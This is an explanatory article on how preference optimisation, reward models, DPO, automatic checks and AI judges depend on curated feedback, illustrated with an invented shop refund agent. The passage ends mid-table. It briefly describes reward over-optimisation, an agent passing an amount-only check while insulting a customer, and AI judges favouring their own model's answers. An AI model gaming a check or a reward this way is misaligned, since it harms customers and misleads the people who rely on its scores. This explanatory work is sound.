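# How preference optimisation and feedback-based refinement depend on curated data and feedback

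## What these methods learn from

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. In feedback-based refinement, a model revises its work in response to criticism or test results. Both come after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. They are needed because learning to predict text does not determine how the model should behave. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers.

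Developers can also show a model good answers to copy, and they usually do this first, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. But writing expert answers takes skill and time, whereas most people who know a subject can say which of two answers they prefer. Unlike a single good answer, a comparison also includes an example of what to avoid. Feedback here means any judgement of a model's output used to improve it, whether from a person, another model or an automatic check such as a unit test.

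In an invented example, an online shop uses a language model to handle customer service and decide on refunds. The model can look up an order, refund up to £200 and pass a case to a human colleague. The shop's rules give customers 30 days to return something they no longer want and 90 days to report goods that arrived damaged. A customer writes that a £38 kettle, delivered 35 days ago, had a cracked lid when she unboxed it this morning, and asks for a refund. The shop samples two replies from the model and asks an experienced member of staff which is better.

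| Label | Response |
|---|---|
| Chosen | I'm sorry about the cracked lid. You have 90 days to report damage, so I've refunded £38 to your card. It should arrive within five working days. |
| Rejected | Thank you for getting in touch. Our return period is 30 days and your order arrived 35 days ago, so I can't offer a refund. |

The customer's message, the two replies and the label together form a preference pair. The label records only which reply was preferred, not that the rejected reply applied the wrong rule. The chosen reply also apologises and grants a refund, so from this pair alone a model could just as easily learn to apologise more, or to grant every refund, as to distinguish damage from a change of mind. Other pairs are needed to rule out the wrong lessons, such as one in which the better reply politely refuses a refund.

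### From a preference to a score

Training needs numbers, and the usual bridge from labels to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every response a score $r$ and makes the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

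Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the chosen reply about the kettle has a score of 2.0 and the rejected reply 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives 0.82, so about 82 in 100 judgements should favour the chosen reply. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) notes that Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. It fitted the formula to people's choices between pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour.

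The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82 per cent, so a score means nothing on its own. The formula also assumes that all judges share one underlying scale and depart from it at random. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it a useful approximation, but it would work less well where judges disagree systematically. If half of the shop's staff believe in generosity and the other half in thrift, the average of their judgements represents neither group's view.

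### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Nobody knows the true scores, so the older method estimates them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard method: supervised fine-tuning on answers that people wrote, then fitting a reward model to people's comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model.

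A reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Training adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss, meaning the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

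With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If the member of staff had reversed the label by mistake, the loss for the same scores would be 1.70, and training would push them towards the wrong order more than four times as strongly as it pushes the correctly labelled pair towards the right one. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the fitted scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the answers written by their labellers had an average score of zero.

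Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has seen. The model being trained, called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses, generates a reply to a prompt. The reward model scores the whole reply, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train their reward model and another 31,000, without human labels, for the reinforcement-learning stage. A limited set of human judgements can therefore guide training on many new responses, as long as the reward model scores those responses accurately.

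That is the reason for a penalty. The reward model learned from replies of a certain kind, and for a reply quite unlike them, say five paragraphs of apology with a refund nobody asked for, its score has no comparison behind it. The objective therefore subtracts something for every departure from the reference model, a fixed copy of the policy as it stood when training began:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \rho(x, y) \,\big], \qquad \rho(x, y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

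In this expression, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, and $\rho$ is the ratio of the first to the second. The log of this ratio, averaged over prompts and the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become twenty times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.3 points, so a score of 2.0 counts as 1.7. A high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a low one allows larger changes that raise the score but increases the risk of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.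 The penalty also discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring response to every prompt.

### Direct preference optimisation

Running this sequence means training several models and sampling from one of them throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip most of it. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference model with each response made more or less probable according to its reward. Read backwards, that solution expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

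$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \rho(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

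$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho(x, y_c) - \beta \log \rho(x, y_r) \big)$$

The first term inside the brackets measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected response. Each is a Bradley-Terry score, computed from the policy instead of a reward model. The logistic function turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response, and the negative logarithm is large when that probability is small.

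At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both terms are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. To reach the 82 per cent of the earlier example at $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of about 3.3 million. Small changes per token can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a model writes. Each reply about the kettle has about thirty tokens, so it is enough for the probability per token to rise by an average of 28 per cent in the chosen reply and fall by an average of 22 per cent in the rejected one.

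In each update, this loss gives the most influence to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly according to the labels. That is sensible when the labels are right, but when a label is wrong, the faulty pair pushes hardest on a policy that has already learned the correct order. Because the loss depends only on a difference, it can also go down while both responses become less probable, provided that the rejected one's probability falls faster. Lambert describes this as common in practice. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which nobody compared.

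DPO removes the separate reward model and the need to sample from the policy during training. It keeps the penalty for leaving the reference model, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes is implicit in the reference probabilities. The need for labelled pairs is also unchanged, since methods of this family learn, in Lambert's words, from "literally the same data" as the older sequence. If anything, they depend on the data more directly, because no intermediate model extends the judgements to new prompts. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive a formula in which the mix of chosen and rejected responses determines the final policy.

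### Fresh responses and old ones

Responses are on-policy if they were sampled from the current version of the model in training, and off-policy if they came from a person, a different model or an older version. On-policy data can become off-policy as training continues. Both kettle replies came from the agent, so at first the pair is on-policy. After a few thousand updates, the agent no longer writes like that, and the same pair is off-policy.

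In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses during training, so the responses are on-policy or nearly so, though the judgements used to train the reward model may be months old. Basic DPO trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling those pairs from the reference model. For public datasets whose source model is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the source of the data. Online versions of DPO sample new pairs from the current policy and label them during training. The reinforcement learning process can also be repeated by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, then training a new reward model and a new policy. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons used responses from the earlier supervised models.

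### Automatic checks

Some of the refund agent's work can be checked without human judgement. Under the shop's rules, the order record shows that the right refund for the kettle is £38, and a short program can compare that figure with what the agent paid. Reinforcement learning from automatic checks, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with such a program. The agent attempts each case several times, the program passes or fails each attempt, and training makes the passing attempts more probable, without using preference pairs. According to Lambert, developers may go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas they normally train a reward model on its pairs only once because they worry it will memorise them. Many also drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because a check is harder to exploit than an estimate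 of human preferences.

The check in the kettle case tests only the amount, so an agent could pay £38, insult the customer and still pass. Checks also require curation. Someone has to assemble cases with known answers and write a program that accepts every correct solution. The cases must be of the right difficulty, because an agent that always passes or always fails gets the same reward for every attempt and has nothing to learn from. Most developers now use checks alongside preferences. In the recipes that Lambert describes, checks strengthen skills such as mathematics and programming, while preference data shape style and the qualities that are hard to specify.

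### Refinement without training

All the methods so far change the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls these methods parameter-driven and contrasts them with parameter-free methods, which add feedback or past experience to the prompt as text. Run-time refinement is parameter-free. Suppose the refund agent drafts the refusal, and a second model, acting as an AI judge, compares the draft with the shop's rules and responds that the customer reported damage, so the 90-day limit applies. The agent reads this feedback and writes a new reply.

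A sentence like that gives more information than a label because it names the fault. Its effect is less durable, though, since it doesn't change the model's weights. The agent may refuse the next customer with a cracked kettle unless someone has stored the criticism and the system adds it to the prompt. If the shop keeps the trajectory (the full record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and the result of each action), the first draft and the corrected reply can also be used as a preference pair for training.

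Each of these methods moves the model's behaviour towards whatever the feedback rewarded, including what it rewarded by accident, which is why the data need care. Training also changes the responses that need judging, so judgements that were adequate at the start may have little bearing on the model some months later, and feedback has to continue. Curating the data and continuing the feedback take money and time, including staff hours, fees for an AI judge, programmers to write the checks and computing to sample the responses. A shop with clear rules and good records could hand much of this work to a program, but one that wants its agent to be tactful needs a person or an AI judge that can recognise tact.

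## Choosing who or what gives the feedback, and in what form

The shop has to choose whether a person, an AI judge or an automatic check makes each judgement of the refund agent's work. It also has to choose whether the judge picks the better of two replies, scores each one, marks them against a list of criteria or writes down what is wrong.

### What each source can assess

Automatic checks suit tasks with a right answer that a program can verify. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives programming, formal proofs and closed exam questions as examples, and contrasts them with research reports, trip planning and creative writing, where success comes in degrees and someone has to read the result. An automatic check applies the same standard to every case, but a flawed program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format or pass a wrong one.

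According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people can judge tone, taste and usefulness, but their judgements vary with instructions, culture, expertise, tiredness and the design of the labelling screen. It lists typical mistakes, such as taking a longer answer for a more helpful one or preferring a fluent but wrong answer. Few annotators can check advanced mathematics or code. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large-scale project to curate preference pairs, people who corrected a language model's labels produced more reliable labels than people who worked without a model, and the gap was widest on objective tasks.

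An AI judge can read anything and costs a small fraction of what a person does, but it needs some understanding of the task, and its preferences affect every label it produces.

| Source | Can assess | Typical errors | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Tone, taste, usefulness, and facts within their expertise | Tiredness, disagreement, a weakness for long or confident answers | Slowly, because each judgement takes someone's time |
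| AI judges | Any text, though unreliably where the judge could not do the task itself | The same leaning towards a style, a position or familiar wording, repeated throughout the data | To millions of judgements |
| Automatic checks | Results with a recognisable right answer | Gaps in the program | Almost without limit, once someone has written the check |

### Noise and bias

In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert offers a rule of thumb for choosing between people and AI judges: human preference data are noisier but less biased than AI-generated preferences. He calls the rule colloquial and says he heard it in early debates about replacing human feedback.

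*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the distinction a form that applies to people and language models alike:

$$\text{judgement} = \text{true value} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise averages out over many judgements, but bias remains. Suppose each member of the shop's staff picks the better of two replies 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Any two of them will agree on only 58 per cent of pairs, but a majority vote of nine will be right on 90 per cent. A reward model averages out noise in a similar way when it fits one set of scores to thousands of unreliable labels. Now suppose an AI judge is right on 80 per cent of pairs, and its mistakes all come from ranking polite refusals below refunds. Asking it nine times produces the same answer each time, and the agent learns to grant refunds that the rules forbid.

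The claim that people have little bias is partly true by definition. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) counts AI labels as biased wherever an AI labeller is more or less likely than human labellers to prefer a given response, so human labels can't be biased in this sense. They can still be biased relative to correctness, as the weakness for fluent wrong answers shows. Some human disagreement also reflects real differences rather than noise, such as the difference between generous and thrifty staff.

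### What happened when AI labels replaced human ones

The early case for AI feedback rests largely on *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers trained models on the same kinds of preference pairs, with either AI or human labels. They used three tasks with existing human labels: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For the AI labels, they asked PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, to explain which of two responses was better. They then took the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as its answer, and averaged them over both orderings of the pair. They used a much smaller version of PaLM 2 for both the reward model and the policy.

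People then judged the trained models' outputs on prompts kept out of training:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the supervised baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the supervised baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

No difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. In harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88 per cent of replies from the AI-feedback model as harmless, compared with 76 per cent for the human-feedback model and 64 per cent for the baseline. The judge did not have to be larger than the policy, since training on labels from the small PaLM 2 still produced summaries that people preferred to the baseline's 68 per cent of the time. Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone.

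In all three tasks, an ordinary reader can tell a good response from a bad one. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, included problems with right answers, and AI labels did much worse on those. They used GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge and had people check 500 of its pairs in each main category. Its labels were right for 78 per cent of open questions, 56 per cent of mathematics problems and 48 per cent of multiple-choice questions, the last of which is no better than chance. The judge tended to favour detailed, attractively presented answers whether or not they were correct.

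Human evaluators preferred the model trained on those labels to the old one, with a win ratio of 58 per cent, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell from 62.9 to 58.3 per cent. Many of the wins came from answers that were already correct and were now better presented. For example, both models answered that a $25 haircut with a 15 per cent tip costs $28.75, and the new one won because it showed the working. In other answers, the extra detail introduced errors. The evaluators' comparisons therefore leaned towards style, much as the AI judge's did, and the decline appeared only when they had to say whether each answer met the request. This counts against the "low bias" half of the rule, at least for pairwise choices.

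Li and colleagues improved the labels by giving the judge the standard answers. The judge first sorted responses into right and wrong, then compared the reasoning only among the right ones. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent on mathematics and 82 per cent on multiple choice, and the satisfaction rate after training was 65.0 per cent. On the 240 test prompts, the original method lost 11 satisfactory answers and the revised one gained five, which is too small a gain to put much weight on.

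Both experiments are now dated. Lambert traces useful AI judging to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so GPT-3.5-turbo's chance-level result doesn't show how well current models judge. But the repair is still relevant, because a judge that cannot work out the answer has to judge something else, and it can always judge how the response is presented.

### AI judges against experts in 2025 and 2026

Several recent tests find that newer model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of research reports, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs. The model agreed with an individual expert 68 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed 58 per cent of the time. With only 50 human judgements, the model's true rate could lie anywhere between 54 and 80 per cent. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026),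 288 paid participants compared written arguments. The model judge matched the majority on 72 per cent of pairs, while two participants agreed 56 per cent of the time.

Results on more specialised material are similar. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) found that a small model, GPT-5-nano, agreed with individual annotators 62 to 80 per cent of the time on questions about engineering and cooking. On average, the annotators agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on engineering and 77 per cent on cooking. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts scored the sentencing factors that a model had extracted from 200 Chinese cases. Scores from the open model Qwen3-32B correlated with the experts' scores almost as strongly as the experts' scores correlated with each other.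 GPT-4o did less well, possibly because it had seen less Chinese law. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews older studies of this kind and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement in subjective domains.

That result is weaker than it sounds. In the shop example, where each staff member is right 70 per cent of the time, a judge that was never wrong would agree with any one of them on 70 per cent of pairs. A judge with a fixed bias and no noise could agree with them well below 70 per cent of the time and still beat the 58 per cent rate at which staff agree with each other. Comparing an AI judge with individual people therefore mostly rewards it for being consistent. Its bias shows more clearly when it is compared with the pooled judgement of many people, because pooling removes much of the human noise.

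*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared AI judges with clinical specialists. The specialists compared several AI models' answers to questions that had come up in patient care, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then did the same task. The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists on which model was best but not on the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means rankings identical to the specialists' and 0 means no relation, Gemini averaged 0.47, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the AI judges generally reported more extreme differences than the specialists did.

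A panel of judges might cancel out individual biases, but only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested a panel on advertising inside AI responses, where people had compared two versions and chosen one or called a tie. A majority vote of eight AI judges matched the human label only about half the time, and a single small model trained on human preferences did better. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found the same pattern in text classification, where language models agreed with each other more than with human annotators. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a group of small judges from different model families tracked human ratings better than one large judge.

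A language model judge can favour text from its own model family, which matters especially when the judge and the policy come from the same developer. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rating feedback on students' work scored AI-written feedback higher than people did and teaching assistants' feedback lower. Using another developer's model may not solve this, because according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, later work traces the preference to familiar text in general as well as to a model's own family. The order of the responses also affects judges, but this bias is easier to reduce. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI judge's agreement with human labels rose from 63 to 69 per cent when the response that people preferred moved from first place to second. Running the comparison in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes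 most of that effect.

Consistency also does not show that a cheap judge is good enough. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that the well-known results for capable judges do not show that smaller models, which a company can run on its own machines, are equally reliable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports a test in which two such judges gave highly repeatable ratings that were only weakly related to a human panel's.

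On this evidence, a strong AI judge can often replace a single annotator, but it is a poor substitute for the pooled view of many experts. The rule of thumb holds up fairly well for AI judges and less well for people, who are noisy but also biased. Lambert advises beginners to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data later. He also cites work that sends most pairs to an AI judge and the hard ones to people, though nobody has worked out the best balance across subjects. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies often find AI labels comparable. The shop could put its returns policy in an AI judge's prompt, have the judge label routine cases, and leave disputes to staff.

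### Choices, scores, rubrics and critiques

People find it easier to choose between two responses than to give precise scores, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* notes. However, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), pairwise comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses, and they hide finer differences of opinion that separate ratings would preserve.

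A numerical score measures how good a response is, so it can show that both responses in a pair are bad. But one person may give a 7 to a response that another would give a 5, and a person's standards can drift during an afternoon. An AI judge's score can reflect its uncertainty. Lee and colleagues had an AI judge rate each response from 1 to 10, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A judge that gives probability 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8 produces a score of 7.1. They used these scores directly as rewards, without preference pairs or a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised baseline's 74 per cent of the time.

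Rubrics break the score into separate criteria, usually written for one prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The criteria include hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. Rubrics for science questions may have 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 for useful content and negative weights for common mistakes.

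For the kettle, a rubric might give 5 points for refunding £38, 3 for explaining the 90-day limit and 1 for acknowledging the damage, and take off 2 for asking for details already in the order record. The chosen reply from the earlier pair would score 9 and the rejected one 0. A curt reply that paid the refund without explanation would score 5. These scores show the agent which parts of a good reply matter most, which the single label did not.

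Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check, and Lambert reports meaningful gains in scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. A language model still normally judges whether a response meets each criterion, and in many training sets a language model also writes the rubrics, often from a reference answer or a general rubric for the subject. Expert time is probably most useful for correcting rubrics, because a change to one criterion affects every response scored against it. The weakness of rubrics is that the agent gets no reward for a desired quality, such as politeness, if nobody lists it.

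A written critique can identify a fault that nobody had listed. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a fundamental flaw of current preference data is that they contain both responses but ignore the actual difference between them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was an early method for training on critiques. A model criticises its own answer against a written principle, such as whether the answer is truthful, and revises it, usually several times with different principles. Developers then fine-tune the model on the final version. In a further stage, a model uses the same principles to label preference pairs.

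The software company Cursor applied critiques differently when it trained Composer 2.5, a coding model. As Lambert describes it, a judge checks the model's trajectories against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds a bug. Training then moves the model's predictions without the hint towards those it makes with the hint. Critiques are harder to combine than labels because someone has to reconcile them instead of taking a majority vote.

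### What the order of two responses leaves out

A pairwise label records which response is better but not by how much. Zhao and colleagues prove that more labels do not necessarily make up for this, even if they are unlimited, error-free and collected on fresh responses throughout training.

Their simplest example has three queries and three strategies. Suppose the refund agent receives two simple messages and one tricky one but cannot tell them apart, so it must use one strategy for all three. The agent can answer at once, pass the case to a colleague, or check the records before answering. The values below are invented but satisfy the example's conditions.

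| Strategy | Simple case 1 | Simple case 2 | Tricky case | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Pass to a colleague | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Check the records first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Checking the records is the best strategy overall, because it takes only a little time on the simple cases and avoids a disaster on the tricky one. But a judge who compares replies to each message never ranks it first, preferring the immediate answer in both simple cases and the colleague in the tricky one.

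The last column uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. The queries act as voters and the strategies as candidates, and answering at once wins by 4 points to 3. Earlier work had shown that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback selects the same winner as a Borda count, because the scores from a Bradley-Terry fit rank strategies by how many comparisons they win if every pair appears equally often. A reward model that could not tell the three messages apart would give answering at once a score of 0.47, checking first 0 and passing the case on minus 0.47. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) treats DPO as equivalent in its analysis of voting and preference training, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid this result.

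A better algorithm would not help either. If the values for checking first were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, its total would drop to 1.3 and answering at once would be the right choice, but all nine comparisons would come out the same. No method that uses only those comparisons can distinguish the two situations, so any such method must do badly in at least one of them.

The general theorem says that for any pretrained model and any method of learning from noiseless comparisons, there is some goal for which

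$$\frac{\text{best average value the model could reach}}{\text{average value it reaches after training}} \geq \Omega\big(\sqrt{m}\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of strategies the model acquired in pretraining. The symbol $\Omega$ means that the ratio grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, with the constant left open. A hundred times as many strategies makes the guaranteed loss ten times as large, but the formula does not give the loss for any particular model. The proof divides the possible queries into groups that any trained version of the model must treat in much the same way, and then picks a goal for which each group needs a different strategy.

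The result assumes that training can change which existing strategy the model applies to which query, but cannot create new strategies. Zhao and colleagues support this view with recent evidence but describe it as part of a lively debate. The result also assumes that there are far more possible queries than strategies or internal categories, so the model can't learn the ideal choice for each query separately. The theorem is a worst-case result, proving that a damaging goal exists but not that ordinary goals are like it. If a refund agent detects the words "cracked lid", it can treat the kettle case differently from a change of mind, and the difficulty is then limited to cases that look alike.

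The assumption furthest from practice is that labels contain no noise. If 95 per cent of judges prefer one reply and only 55 per cent prefer another, the larger majority suggests a larger difference in quality. If the noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula used for reward models and DPO, enough noisy labels reveal the true values, and earlier work proved that learning can then succeed. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify that real noise follows this formula. Under a variant in which the odds depend on the ratio of the values themselves, they prove a loss that grows with $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$.

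The low noise of AI judges therefore has a drawback, because a judge that always gives the same verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Developers can keep the judge's probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, but the overstated differences in the clinical test suggest that these probabilities need checking against human judgments.

Zhao and colleagues argue that this problem arises in practice when models reason. Reasoning models often backtrack, stopping to question and correct an earlier step. Most of the backtracking in the DeepSeek R1 responses they analysed was unnecessary, but it is hard to predict when a model will need to backtrack. Backtracking therefore resembles checking the records first. For each of 50 questions, they selected two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human annotator. It chose the direct answer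 in a substantial majority of cases, whether it was given detailed instructions or a single terse question.

The experiment shows a preference that could discourage backtracking, but Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on these labels to test whether it would stop backtracking. They also used only pairs in which both answers were correct, which excluded cases where backtracking prevents a wrong answer. An ordinary dataset would include such cases. The theorem is best read as a warning about cautious strategies that have a small drawback every time but occasionally prevent a large loss. It applies less well where the same kind of reply is better for nearly every similar query, as with following instructions or keeping a polite tone, and preference training has worked well there.

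Fixing this takes relatively few numerical judgements. With a number that grows only as the square of the logarithm of $m$, a method exists that keeps its loss below a fixed limit however many strategies there are. Judges can rate how much better one response is, or simply flag especially bad ones. Where success is close to all-or-nothing, they can instead call a tie unless one response is clearly better. The shop could keep its pairwise labels and add a box for staff to tick when the worse reply would have cost a customer money or broken a rule.

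## Choosing the prompts and responses to compare

Before anyone labels a pair, the shop has to decide which customer messages to use and which two replies to compare for each. It could pair the agent's best reply with its worst, two replies that differ by one sentence, or a reply from an expensive model with one from a cheap model. The agent learns something different from each kind of pair, even though the label takes the same form.

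The responses in an informative pair differ in something the agent has yet to learn, and preferably in little else. If two refunds are almost identical, the preference label is close to random, so the agent learns little from it. The agent also learns little from comparing a good refund with a page of gibberish. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy orders wrongly, and the policy should soon order this one correctly.

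It is not obvious whether the chosen reply must be excellent or only better than the rejected one. This affects the budget, because excellent replies need a skilled writer or a strong model, while a poor reply and a slightly better one cost almost nothing.

### The policy that DPO aims for

Pan and colleagues work out which policy would minimise DPO's loss for a given mix of responses. Let $\pi_c(y \mid x)$ be the share of chosen responses to prompt $x$ that are response $y$, and $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ its share of the rejected ones. The best policy is then

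$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\propto$ means that the values on the right still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

Counting pairs shows why. Suppose that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from their two distributions, and that A and B are two possible responses. A beats B in the data with a frequency proportional to A's share of the chosen responses times B's share of the rejected ones. B beats A with a frequency proportional to B's chosen share times A's rejected share. The odds that A beats B are therefore A's ratio of chosen share to rejected share, divided by B's ratio. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy predicts these odds, so each response's score must be the logarithm of its own ratio, plus a constant. In DPO the score is also $\beta$ times the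 logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began. Setting the two expressions equal, dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the formula.

This argument holds even if judges do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it assumes that responses are drawn independently. Real datasets violate this assumption when they use the best and worst responses from a single batch.

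Suppose the agent can answer the message about the kettle in three ways, and the shop samples the rejected replies from the reference model, so they follow that model's distribution.

| Reply | Reference and rejected | Chosen | Ratio | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Pass to a colleague | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
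| Refund | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

At $\beta = 1$, the reference and rejected probabilities cancel, so the policy matches the chosen distribution exactly. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent is 2, so the ratios become 0.16, 1 and 6.25. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.08, 0.30 and 1.25, and dividing by their total of 1.63 gives the last column. The agent then grants the refund more often than the chosen replies did. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used in their experiments, the refund's share would be 99.98 per cent.

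Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO, illustrating this with the case of $\beta = 1$. At lower values of $\beta$, the formula supports only a weaker conclusion. The policy can do better than the average chosen response, because it concentrates on whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, but it can't produce a fourth reply that is better than all three. Real training also stops well short of this optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

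The formula also suggests that the rejected responses matter less once they clearly differ from the chosen ones. If one dataset rejects gibberish and another rejects insults, and neither appears among the chosen responses, the ratio is close to zero in both cases and the resulting policies are much the same.

### Responses that nobody compared

Pan and colleagues prove another, stricter theorem that a DPO update does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. The shop would then have to include an excellent reply in its data to teach the model to write one.

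The proof adjusts each response separately, as if the policy were a table with one entry per response. In a neural network, all responses share the same parameters, so an update that makes "I've refunded £38" more probable will usually make "I've refunded £24" more probable too. DPO also often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and the lost probability can go to responses outside the data.

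An experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. They asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to include bold sections in its answers, and it wrote 5.9 on average. They then trained it in several ways on answers with exactly two or three bold sections.

| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
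| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Imitating answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 sections | 6.1 |

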